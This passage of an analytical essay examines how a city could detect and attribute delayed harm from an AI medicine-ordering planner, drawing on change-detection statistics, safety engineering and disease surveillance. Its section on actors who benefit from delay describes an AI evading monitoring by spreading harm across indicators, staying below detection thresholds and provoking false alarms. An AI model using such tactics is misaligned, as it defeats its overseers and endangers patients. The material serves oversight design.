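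People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted. To test this, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so the discomfort continued after people had stopped remarking on its cause. Twitter users do not represent the whole population, and people can notice something without posting about it, so the study is better evidence for a memory of a few years than for any exact figure.

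Moore and colleagues then applied this memory to 40 high-emissions climate simulations of the 21st century. The warming was very large compared with 1981 to 2010, but temperatures were only slightly above the moving baseline, and in 26% of years they were below it.

Monitoring software can miss a slow harm if its baseline is repeatedly updated. Suppose an indicator rises by 0.1 standard deviations a year, and analysts compare it with an average that is in effect five years old. After 20 years the indicator has risen by two standard deviations, but it appears to be only 0.5 above normal, as it has for the past 15 years. A CUSUM chart designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation does not, on average, accumulate any evidence from a deviation that small. Analysts have good reason to update their baselines, because populations grow and laboratories change their tests, and these changes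 would set off false alarms if the baseline were fixed. They can reduce the risk of missing a slow rise by also comparing the indicator with its level before the AI system was introduced, although this second comparison will produce more false alarms.

### Finding the cause

The city can learn from an alarm that resistance has risen, but not that the medicine planner caused it. Statisticians treat identifying the kind of change as a separate problem, which *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022) calls change diagnosis. Diagnosis can be slow, and a test that Lorden devised for choosing among several hypotheses helps to explain why. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe it, the test compares the hypotheses in pairs and accepts one only when the evidence favours it strongly enough over every other hypothesis.

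How long the test takes depends on the rival explanation whose predictions are closest to those of the true one. If the two predict weekly readings that differ by s standard deviations, and investigators accept a 1% chance of choosing the rival, they need roughly 2 ln(100)/s² weeks of data. That is about nine weeks if s is 1 and 147 weeks if s is 0.25. If both explanations predict the same readings, investigators can't tell them apart no matter how much data they collect.

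Investigators usually distinguish between explanations by comparing groups that were exposed to a possible cause with groups that were not. Suppose ten of the city's hospitals use the planner and ten similar ones order by hand. Over two years, the resistant share rises from 2% to 8% in the first group and from 2% to 5% in the second. Travellers, farms and prescribing trends affected both groups, so the planner probably accounts for the extra three percentage points. The true effect may be larger, because patients carry resistant bacteria between the two groups of hospitals.

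If all 20 hospitals use the planner, the investigators can't make this comparison. They see only a rise from 2% to 8%, and the planner may have caused all, some or none of it, because anything else that changed in the city at about the same time could also explain it. A successful AI system is especially likely to create this problem, because competing hospitals will want it too and may adopt it within months, long before a harm that takes a year to develop. After that, the only evidence of the planner's effect within the city may be that resistance appeared slightly earlier in the hospitals that adopted it first.

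The investigators could look at another city, although it will differ in other ways. They could also take some hospitals off the planner as a new comparison group, but resistance can persist after its cause has gone, and those hospitals would again need staff to plan their orders. Keeping a few hospitals off the planner from the start would be easier, but their patients would miss its benefits.

Records of when an AI system changed can help with both detection and attribution. Moustakides analysed cases in which a change can begin only at certain observable moments, such as earthquakes that may damage a building. His formulas show how much sooner the city would detect a rise in resistance if the rise could begin only when the developers update the planner. With a shift of 0.25 and one false alarm in ten years, the average delay falls from 66 weeks to about 52 if updates come about once a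 year at random times, but only to about 65 if they come about once a week. If a planner changes its orders every day, investigators have too many possible starting points for the dates to be of much use.

Harm is even harder to trace to an AI system when the system's effects pass through human decisions. If an AI system orders a city's antibiotics, for example, doctors prescribe what the pharmacy has in stock, and a patient's record shows the doctor's choice but not the order that led to it. Until investigators trace the cause, the city can isolate infected patients but has no clear reason to change the antibiotic order.

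### When someone benefits from the delay

The calculations so far assume that nobody is trying to delay the alarm. A company may have reason to delay it if tracing a harm to its product would hurt sales, and so might an AI system with a goal that its overseers would stop. Either would gain little by choosing when the harm starts, because Lorden's measure already assumes the worst moment. Moustakides defends the measure partly for this reason. Less pessimistic measures assume that the timing of the change does not depend on what the observer has seen so far.

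Weakening the signal works much better. Suppose a harm would shift one indicator by 1, which an observer would detect in nine weeks. If an actor spreads the harm over four indicators, so that each shifts by 0.25, an observer who watches any one of them needs 66 weeks, and one who combines all four needs 26. An actor who knows the chart's design can keep the harm just below half the shift that the chart is meant to detect. An actor can also provoke so many false alarms that observers raise their threshold, which makes them slower to detect real harm.

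Taking fewer measurements has a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. If the planner's cuts to reagents leave the laboratories testing only a quarter as many cultures, chance variation doubles relative to the signal, so a shift of 0.25 becomes one of 0.125. If the threshold allows one false alarm in ten years, the average detection delay then rises from 66 weeks to about 140, which is longer than the city's 24-month correction window.

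## When a guarantee may count on a human response

The medicine planner's proof covers 30 days. Any claim that the city is also safe after that is conditional. The harm stays bounded if people detect the resistance and respond within 24 months. This claim can be correct and still protect nobody, because it does not ensure that people will detect the resistance and respond in time.

Computer scientists use conditional claims to verify systems that are too large to check in one piece. They prove that one part behaves correctly on some assumption about the rest, and then prove that the rest satisfies the assumption. They call this assume-guarantee reasoning. For the city, the two steps would be:

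1. If the city responds within 24 months, the resistant share of infections stays below 20%.
2. The city responds within 24 months.

Together, these two steps imply that the resistant share stays below 20%. The developers may be able to prove the first step with a model of how resistance spreads. The second has to rest on evidence about laboratories, officials and factories, because the world model assumes little about human behaviour.

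### Vacuous guarantees

In logic, a conditional statement is true whenever its condition is false. The first step above is therefore true of a city that never responds, even if every infection there becomes resistant.

Engineers ran into this problem in model checking, in which a program checks whether every possible behaviour of a design satisfies a given property. *LASA* (2025), a paper on the security of computer chips, repeats the standard example of a rule that a grant must eventually follow every request. A system in which nothing ever sends a request satisfies this rule, but only vacuously, because the situation it covers never arises.

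Beatty and Bryant called the problem "antecedent failure" in 1994, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). Ilan Beer and colleagues published a way to detect it in 1997, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended detection to a wider class of properties. *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains that commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step, because a passing result is worth little unless someone has confirmed that it is meaningful.

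*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes such a check for rules with time limits. Suppose a rule requires that any request in the first five seconds be acknowledged within ten. The program also tests a second rule, that no request occurs in those five seconds. If the system satisfies the second rule, it satisfies the first vacuously, because there is no request to acknowledge.

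A health authority could make the same mistake. Suppose it requires an effective response within 13 months of every alarm about resistance. If the planner cuts reagents so far that the laboratories never raise an alarm, the authority meets its target while resistance spreads. An auditor would have to compare the number of alarms raised with the number that should have been raised.

An automatic check for vacuity would not find every problem of this kind. A world model that assumes little about people allows for a city that responds in time and for one that never does. The condition holds in some of these futures, so the guarantee is not vacuous in the model, although the real city may never respond. Safety plans written in ordinary prose don't get even this check. *Bounded Loops* reports a similar gap in the software that runs AI agents, where people write the tests that decide whether the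 work is finished by hand, and no tool checks those tests for vacuity.

### False, untested and undermined assumptions

A guarantee can therefore be hollow without being vacuous in the technical sense. A guarantee is hollow if its protection depends on an assumption about human response that is false, untested or undermined by the system itself, and these defects need different remedies.

The assumption is false if, for example, the drug manufacturer needs nine months instead of four to restart production. The city's total delay is then 26 months, so its response comes two months too late. Someone could have discovered this before deployment by asking the manufacturer. Once the developers know, they have to find another supplier, keep a larger reserve or stop relying on the response.

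Nobody has good reason to believe an untested assumption, even though it may be true. The city's estimate that officials will need one month to order a change might come from a diagram of who reports to whom. An exercise could show whether they would order it within a month when the evidence is incomplete and three departments disagree about the cause.

The third defect is harder to find, because the assumption may be true when people test it and become false after deployment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles safely. Its developers may conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles. But once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the earlier result may no longer apply. In the city, the laboratories might pass every exercise before the planner arrives and fail a year later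 because they lack reagents. Over a longer period, the city may also lose the staff who could take over the work again.

The assume-guarantee argument then becomes circular, because the planner's orders are safe only if the laboratories can respond, which they can do only if those orders supply them. The developers can break the circle by writing the responders' needs into the safety specification, which could require that the laboratories always have enough reagents for a stated number of cultures a week and that some hospitals keep enough staff to order by hand. Both conditions concern stocks and rosters, so the world model can include them without predicting how anyone will behave.

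### How an unverified response affects the total risk

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of Dalrymple's ARIA programme, gives an example of a numerical safety specification. The probability that the AI controller harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the planner's developers have proved a bound of 1 in 10,000 for the 30 days. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100 chance that its orders during that time start a delayed harm, and a 1 in 10 chance that the response to such a harm fails. The total risk is then

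0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

or 11 in 10,000. (The sum slightly overstates the risk, because both kinds of harm could happen.) Ten of those 11 come from the part that nobody has verified. The table shows what happens if one of the figures changes.

| Change | Total risk per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Proof ten times as strong | 10.1 |
| Delayed harm ten times less likely | 2 |
| Response fails 1 time in 100 | 2 |
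| Response fails half the time | 51 |
| No response at all | 101 |

Researchers would reduce the total by less than a tenth if they made the proof ten times as strong. They would reduce it far more by making delayed harms rarer or the response more reliable.

The response credit is the reduction in estimated risk that comes from assuming people will intervene. Here it is 90 in 10,000, the difference between the last row and the first. Most of the planner's apparent safety depends on whether that credit is justified.

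Renewing the guarantee does not change the proportions. If the developers renew it 24 times, and each period carries the same independent risk, the total risk over two years is about 2.6%, of which their proofs account for only about 0.24 percentage points.

### Why independence matters

The 1 in 10 in this calculation must be the probability that the response fails when the planner has started a delayed harm. The response might fail in only one in ten outbreaks of other kinds. But if the planner tends to cut reagents in the same months in which it substitutes antibiotics, the response to the resulting resistance might fail half the time. The total would then be 51 in 10,000, and no one could tell this from the laboratories' record in earlier outbreaks.

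Adding responders helps less if they tend to fail together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, and fail independently, both fail at most once in n² times. So if the city asks a national laboratory to watch for resistance too, and each laboratory independently misses one harm in ten, both miss one in a hundred. But if half of each laboratory's failures come from a reagent shortage that affects both at once, both miss about 5% of harms, five times as many as if they failed independently.

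Engineers call this a common-cause failure. HSE recommends guarding against it with protective systems that use different technologies, physical separation and independent utilities. For the city, a water company that tests sewage for resistant bacteria and buys its own supplies would be a better second observer than another hospital laboratory on the planner's list.

### How engineers limit response credit

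Chemical engineers have long had to decide how much to rely on people, and one method they use is layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong, multiply this by each protective layer's probability of failure, and compare the result with a target. Suppose a control fault would overfill a fuel tank once in ten years, an operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank should then overflow about once in 10,000 years.

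The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, so the method has strict rules about what counts as a layer. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, names three:

1. Each layer must be independent of the initial fault and of the other layers.
2. It must be able to prevent the accident by itself. For a person, this means detecting the problem, thinking and acting.
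3. The company must have documents that demonstrate all this.

Chambers, an engineer who assessed the studies that British fuel depots submitted after the Buncefield fire, found that companies often considered only whether an operator would detect a hazard, and not whether the operator would then act on it. He also lists cases in which HSE would refuse any credit for an operator. These include operators who rely on the same sensor as the control system, since a broken sensor would cause the accident and hide it, operators who have to use the same valve as another layer of protection, and operators who have other demands on their time. Many plans to rely on society would fail on all three counts. For example, the city's supply office works from the planner's stock records, runs the planner and has plenty of other work.

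Even when an operator meets the rules, a company can claim only a limited reduction in risk from the operator's response. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim one failure in a hundred, but no better. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets a similar limit, letting a company claim that an alarm with an operator reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims more must meet the standard for safety instrumented systems, which include automatic shut-offs.

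These figures apply to someone trained for that particular alarm who has a simple written procedure that is always the same. In its guidance, HSE also asks companies to state and verify the operator's workload and performance. Nobody has such a procedure for an unforeseen harm, so the 1 in 10 chance of failure used in the planner's calculation is optimistic.

The figures can also go out of date. Chambers asks how anyone can establish that operators are still as reliable as the original analysis estimated, and warns that analysts who work only at a desk make false assumptions about how operators do their jobs. Before the Buncefield fire, operators both controlled the filling of the tanks and protected against overfilling. Afterwards, depots added a final electromechanical layer of protection that did not depend on operators.

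### Thirty minutes without operators

Nuclear engineers also limit how soon an analysis may count on a human response. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets the expectation that no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. For faults that develop faster than that, safety systems should start automatically and need no human help.

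Operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. Under the 30-minute rule, designers must therefore build safety systems large enough to cope without operators during that time. The 30 minutes are not based on measurements of how long operators take. If operators need longer to understand a fault and plan their response, analysts must use the longer time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also advises analysts not to count on operators' actions until after a conservatively chosen delay, such as 30 minutes in the control room and 60 minutes elsewhere in the plant.

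The rule has exceptions. A crane driver, for instance, may get credit for reacting sooner, because the driver already controls the load, can easily see the fault and only has to stop the crane. Operators may also step in early to support a safety system, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly. ONR is more cautious about severe accidents, which operators know only from exercises and simulators.

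If a company can't justify its claims about operators, ONR wants it to change the plant or how the plant runs, or to reduce the claims to what it can justify. A comparable rule for the medicine planner would require the city to stay safe without human help for at least as long as people need to respond. The city needs 21 months to respond, but the proof covers one month, and only the slow growth of the bacteria protects the patients for the other 20.

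Extending the whole proof to 21 months would lower its bound to about 0.53, at an error rate of 0.001 a day. The developers might instead extend only the ceiling on broad-spectrum antibiotics, or try to speed up the response.

### A following distance with a response time

Some guarantees include the response time as a number. One is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It gives rules for keeping a self-driving car from causing an accident, including one that sets how far a car must stay behind another in the same lane.

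The calculation imagines that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. During the response time ρ, the rear car does the worst thing the model allows and accelerates. It then brakes, possibly more gently than the front car. The smallest distance that prevents a collision is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it will apply, and B is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

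Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared.

| Response time | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 79 m |
| 1 second | 103 m |
| 2 seconds | 152 m |
| 5 seconds | 319 m |

A computer might respond in half a second, but a person who has to take over from an automated car may need much longer, especially after looking away from the road. If a developer relies on that person to respond but calculates the safe distance using the computer's response time, the car can be far too close to other vehicles even though the formula is correct.

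No car can react instantly, so the control strategy would be impossible to carry out if the model left out the response time, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, points out. The rear car may drive normally while the distance is safe, and must start braking within ρ seconds once the distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

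This guarantee is also conditional, because if the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. A very high B would cover more cases, but at the extreme every driver would have to treat the car in front as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values. A regulator can measure how hard cars brake and see at once how much extra distance a slower response requires.

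The city could write a similar rule for resistance. Its response takes 13 months after the alarm. If the resistant share grows by 10% a month, it multiplies by about 3.5 in that time, so the laboratories have to raise the alarm before the share passes 5.8%. If it could grow by 15% a month, the limit is 3.3%. Officials could argue about these numbers and correct them, which they can't do if the safety plan merely assumes that somebody will respond.

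### A backup that can recover

Engineers can sometimes prove that a backup will work. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture. It combines a main controller with a simpler backup controller, whose only purpose is to bring the system to a safe state. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Before each of its actions, the following happens:

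1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. A verifier tries to prove that, after this action, the backup would still very probably be able to bring the system to a safe state.
3. If the proof succeeds in time, the system takes the action.
4. If it fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The verifier proved at the previous step that the backup could recover from the present state.

Each step preserves the ability to recover, so a proof for one step extends by induction to all later ones, and there is no need to predict what the main controller will do next year. The design requires a world model good enough to show that the backup can recover, and a starting state from which it can.

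For the medicine supply, the backup could be a fixed rule that orders last year's quantities. Before the planner made a substitution, the verifier would check that this rule could still keep every hospital stocked afterwards. It would reject any order that left too little in reserve for the rule to do so.

When a safety plan relies on society, people replace the backup controller, but nobody proves before each order that they could still recover. There may also be no automatic switch to the human response. The backup controller takes over as soon as a proof fails, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, whereas people usually have to notice a harm first. Unlike a backup controller, the city's microbiologists also have other duties, including to patients who are waiting.

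Dalrymple's programme gives people important roles in building and auditing the world model, setting acceptable risks and deciding whether to deploy a system. Most of this work comes before deployment, so it does not replace people who can stop a delayed harm afterwards. His possible early applications include supply chains, and he prefers areas that scientists already understand and can measure well. Antibiotic stocks fit that description better than the resistance caused by how people use them.

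### Does an unreliable response still help?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Green was writing about oversight of individual decisions, but a city that relies on its laboratories to catch the planner's delayed harms makes a similar assumption.

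Protection can be useful even if it is imperfect. In the planner's case, a response that fails half the time still reduces the total risk from 101 in 10,000 to 51 in 10,000. Engineers use several layers of protection because they expect each one to fail sometimes. Dismissing the city's laboratories because they miss half of all delayed harms would give up a large benefit.

This reply is correct if the rest of the system stays the same. But suppose the developers rely on the response and so accept a planner that is three times as likely to start a delayed harm. Even if the response stops half of those harms, the total risk is 151 in 10,000, which is higher than the original planner's risk with no response. The disagreement is partly about how institutions behave once they believe somebody is watching. A city can avoid the problem by judging the planner without any credit for the response and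 treating the laboratories as extra protection. If the planner is acceptable only with that credit, the city needs good evidence that the credit is justified.

### A checklist for response credit

Tests are one form of good evidence, but even a modest claim requires many of them. To be 95% confident that a response fails less than one time in ten, analysts need 29 independent exercises without a failure, and for less than one time in a hundred they need 299. A city that holds two exercises a year would take almost 15 years to support the first claim, and its staff and laboratories would change in the meantime. Self-driving cars present the same difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that developers would have to drive 30 billion miles to show that a car causes no more than one fatal accident in a billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

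Exercises can also be too easy. If the organisers tell everyone that the medicine supply is causing the resistance, they test only the last part of the response. A better exercise would give the laboratories realistic data and leave them to find out whether anything is wrong.

An analyst who wants to claim response credit for the medicine planner can work through five conditions:

| Condition | What the analyst has to show | The city with the medicine planner |
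|---|---|---|
| Stated delay | The time from the start of the harm to an effective response, on cautious assumptions, is shorter than the correction window | 21 months against 24, but both figures are estimates |
| Tested performance | Responders have succeeded in realistic exercises or comparable real cases | No exercises so far |
| Independence | The system and its harms do not weaken the responders | The planner controls the laboratories' reagents |
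| Authority | Named people can order every necessary measure | The health authority can change the orders, but can't make a manufacturer restart production |
| Capacity | Responders can handle this harm along with others | The same few specialists handle every outbreak |

The city meets the first condition only on paper and fails the others at least in part. It could guarantee the reagents in the planner's specification, sign a contract with the manufacturer, train more specialists and begin regular exercises. Until it does, the analyst should claim no response credit and put the planner's risk at 101 in 10,000 instead of 11 in 10,000.

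## Epidemics and disease surveillance

Nobody has tested the city's response to resistant infections, so evidence about how well such a response works has to come from real cases, and infectious diseases offer many. Governments pay people to watch for outbreaks, and researchers can often use patients' records and the pathogen's genes to work out when an outbreak began. They can then estimate how long it took to detect, whereas in many other fields that delay is a guess.

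*Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) estimates when the first person in Hubei, China, caught the virus that causes COVID-19. The table compares COVID-19 with two earlier outbreaks, HIV and Ebola. For COVID-19 and Ebola, the international alarm is the day the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern. WHO had no such declaration in the 1980s, so for HIV the table gives the year WHO set up a global AIDS programme.

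| Outbreak | First infection | Recognition | International alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | About 4 November 2019 | Late December 2019, with several hundred people infected | 30 January 2020, with about 7,800 confirmed cases |
| Ebola in West Africa | December 2013 | March 2014, with 49 reported cases | 8 August 2014, with about 1,800 reported cases |
| HIV | Early 20th century or before | June 1981, with five patients described and probably 100,000 or more people infected | 1987, with millions infected |

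In West Africa, it took about three months to recognize the Ebola epidemic and another four and a half to raise the international alarm. During those four and a half months, reported cases doubled about five times, or once every 27 days on average. Perfect surveillance would have removed only the delay in recognition. The epidemic eventually reached more than 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths.

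With HIV, nearly all the delay came before anyone recognized the epidemic. Infected people stay well for years and then fall ill with infections that doctors already know, so the virus spread for more than half a century before anyone saw a pattern. The epidemic's starting date is also the least certain. Pekar and colleagues point out that the sampled viruses descend from a common ancestor in Kinshasa in the early 20th century, but that the virus probably passed from a chimpanzee to a person in Cameroon many years earlier.

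### The first weeks of COVID-19

Pekar and colleagues faced the same gap between a common ancestor and a first infection. They compared 583 virus genomes from China. Mutations accumulate at a fairly steady rate, so the differences between genomes show roughly when their last common ancestor existed, which was about 9 December 2019. But doctors later diagnosed a case from 1 December, and newspapers reported one from 17 November, so some early branches of the virus must have died out before anyone sampled them.

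To estimate how much earlier the outbreak began, the researchers simulated 1,000 epidemics that each started with one person. They kept only the combinations of simulation and genetic date that produced a case by 17 November. In these, the first infection occurred around 4 November, and probably no earlier than mid-October. If the newspaper reports are wrong and the case of 1 December was the first known case, the estimate moves to about 17 November. The detection delay was therefore six to eight weeks.

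The median doubling time for cases in the simulations was 4.1 days. The first four rows below give figures from Pekar and colleagues, and the last two extrapolate from those figures using that doubling time.

| Date | What happened | People infected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | First infection | 1 |
| 17 November | Earliest case in newspaper reports | 4 |
| 1 December | Earliest case in the scientific literature | 9 |
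| 1 January | A few days after recognition | 1,000 |
| 20 January | First public statement that people infect each other | 25,000 |
| 23 January | Authorities close off Wuhan | 41,000 |

The last two figures depend heavily on the doubling time. Pekar and colleagues also tried doubling times of 3.1 and 5.3 days, which would give 70,000 and 12,000 infected people on 20 January. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* reports that doctors eventually confirmed 3,072 cases with symptoms that began between 10 December and 19 January, so with any of these doubling times, most infected people were missing from the count.

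Better hospital surveillance could have detected the outbreak in Wuhan only one or two weeks earlier, because in the simulations hospital admissions did not rise until the middle or end of December 2019. Counting back from 1 January gives about 56 people infected on 15 December. After the outbreak was recognized, infections multiplied about 41-fold in the 22 days between 1 January and the city's closure. Closing it a week earlier would have left about 13,000 people infected instead of 41,000.

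An alarm at the very start would have had a different problem, because a health authority that closed a city after every first infection would usually be stopping an outbreak that was about to end anyway. About 70% of the simulated outbreaks died out by themselves, usually after a single infection, and none of those exceeded 44 infections. When the researchers halved each person's number of contacts to represent a rural area, 94.5% died out.

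### Reports from doctors and laboratories

Most surveillance starts with a sick person. The patient has to seek care, and a doctor or nurse has to suspect something unusual and take a sample. A laboratory tests the sample, often in another town. Someone then reports the result to a public health office, which decides whether to investigate. Each step takes time and can fail.

In 2021, public health experts proposed a target, known as 7-1-7, for detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the public health authorities within one day of detecting it. The authorities then have seven days to complete seven initial response actions, including an investigation, laboratory confirmation, infection control in clinics and advice to the public.

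*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 health events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Only 11 (27%) met the whole target.

| Stage | Target | Median | Longest | Share that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 24 days | 71% |
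| First response | 7 days | 8 days | 72 days | 49% |

More events met all three targets than the roughly 19% expected if success at each stage were independent, so delays tended to fall on the same events. Diseases spread by insects or other carriers took a median of 38 days to detect. None of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met all three targets, and the first response to them took a median of 31 days. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, a group of severe diseases that includes Lassa fever, met all three.

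Officials from the five countries also named the obstacles that had delayed them. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not know about the disease or did not suspect it (12 of 41 obstacles). The most common obstacle to notification was failure to pass on reports. During the response, officials most often lacked the money and other resources to begin, and next most often lacked protective equipment, medical supplies and laboratory confirmation.

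A later evaluation in Thailand had better results. Thailand tested 7-1-7 in 2024 and extended it nationwide in 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers all 1,435 events that met the national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025, and 50% of them met the full target. Health workers detected 85% of events in time, but only 71% of those involving dangerous communicable diseases. No events in hotels met the full target. The two studies can't show that detection and response improved worldwide, because they cover different countries and Bochner and colleagues used events that officials had selected. By mid-2025, researchers were also evaluating the target in Liberia and Cambodia, as *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* describe.

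Both success rates probably overstate how well surveillance works, since outbreaks that nobody notices can't appear in the data. Timing also starts late. For a disease new to an area, it starts when the first known patient develops symptoms, and for a disease that is always present, it starts when cases have risen by a set amount above their usual level. A country can also meet the target while the outbreak is still growing, because the first response only begins to bring it under control. If infections double every 4.1 days, they increase almost 13-fold over the full 15 days.

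### Sequencing without a suspect

Some surveillance can detect infections in people who never see a doctor. Infected people shed traces of a pathogen into sewage, often without feeling ill, so one sample from a treatment plant can represent a whole town. Scientists have searched sewage for poliovirus since the 1960s, according to *Comparative Analysis of Viral Communities in Hospital, University and Urban Wastewater*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has also collected nose swabs from volunteer travellers at airports, and wastewater from aircraft, to find infections as they arrive from abroad.

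Most laboratory tests look for one known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic fragments of everything in a sample, and software then looks for sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common. The method can in principle find a pathogen that no one has seen before, but this is difficult because the pathogen's fragments make up a tiny part of the total.

SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes how to estimate the fraction of genetic fragments in wastewater that would come from a virus if 1% of people were infected. The method compares how common a known virus is in wastewater data with public health estimates of how many people had it. If the fraction is one in ten million, a sample of a billion fragments would contain about 100 from the virus when 1% of people have it, but only one, which is weak evidence,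 when 0.01% do.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2021 and is now part of SecureBio, has modelled what earlier detection would cost. In the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate MVP* (2024), the total cost is a fixed amount for each sample plus an amount for each fragment sequenced. For a given virus and sampling schedule, the amount of sequencing needed is proportional to

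2^(t/d) / c

where c is the share of people infected by the time of detection, t is the delay before results arrive, and d is the doubling time. Detection at a tenth of the infected share takes ten times as much sequencing. A laboratory that returns results two doubling times late needs four times as much to make up for it.

The example of Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, shows how much time the extra sequencing would save. The dates below assume that 1,000 people were infected by 1 January, that infections doubled every 4.1 days, and that sequencing results were available immediately.

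| Share infected at the alarm | Number of people | Date of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110,000 | 29 January, if growth had continued |
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 15 January |
| 0.01% | 1,100 | 1 January |
| 0.001% | 110 | 19 December |

Each tenfold increase in sequencing brings detection forward by about two weeks. Doctors in Wuhan recognised the outbreak in late December, so sequencing would have detected it earlier only if it could find the virus when fewer than about one person in 10,000 had it. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, using a model of three kinds of surveillance. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, followed by wearable sensors, but neither had an advantage over symptom monitoring when a disease spread very easily or caused obvious illness.

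Disease surveillance researchers know that detecting an outbreak at 1% prevalence is late. In the forum discussion *Sample Prevalence vs Global Prevalence*, one participant estimates that London reached 1% for COVID-19 around 22 March 2020, the day before the British government announced a national lockdown. The discussion also includes a wish for enough funding to make detection at 0.01% or 0.001% realistic to consider.

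Nasal swabs may give earlier warning than wastewater. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* compares daily sequencing of swabs with very deep weekly sequencing of wastewater, for a virus shed in about the same way as SARS-CoV-2. With the inputs its developers chose, swabs were about twice as sensitive. The main cost was collection for swabs and sequencing for wastewater. Swabs may also detect a virus unusually early if one of the first people sampled happens to be infected. Grimm and Bradshaw (2024), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*, note that most existing swab programmes look only for particular species.

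The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater data comes from CASPER, an American network described in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*. Between December 2023 and December 2025, its members sequenced about a billion pairs of fragments from each of 1,206 samples, taken at 27 sites that serve 13 million people in nine states. The results followed the rise and fall of COVID-19, influenza A and another common respiratory virus. This is good evidence that the method works for familiar viruses at ordinary levels, but much weaker evidence that it would find an unfamiliar one early. Elsewhere, surveillance lost support in 2025, when the United States closed USAID, an aid agency that had paid for disease surveillance in many poorer countries, and gave notice that it would leave WHO.

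Analysts also have to judge what the sequencing finds. Wastewater contains many previously unknown viruses, and *Revealing the hidden burden* notes that scientists often do not know whether they cause disease. If analysts raised an alarm for each of them, they would soon have the false alarm rate of the health authority with 1,000 indicators. They can narrow the search to sequences that are becoming exponentially more common, but they need several readings to see that growth.

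### Why early detection can still fail

Responders who find an outbreak early may still lack a measure that can stop it. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked when it is enough to isolate people as soon as they show symptoms. Their answer depends on the basic reproduction number, R₀, and on θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or from people who never have any. If responders isolate a fraction ε of patients at the first symptoms, each infected person goes on to infect on average

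R = R₀(1 − ε + εθ)

others. The outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. With perfect isolation (ε = 1) this becomes θ < 1/R₀, which means that each infected person must infect fewer than one other before falling ill. The last column of the table turns this condition round, and gives the highest R₀ at which perfect isolation would still work.

| Disease | R₀ | θ | Highest R₀ that isolation can control |
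|---|---|---|---|
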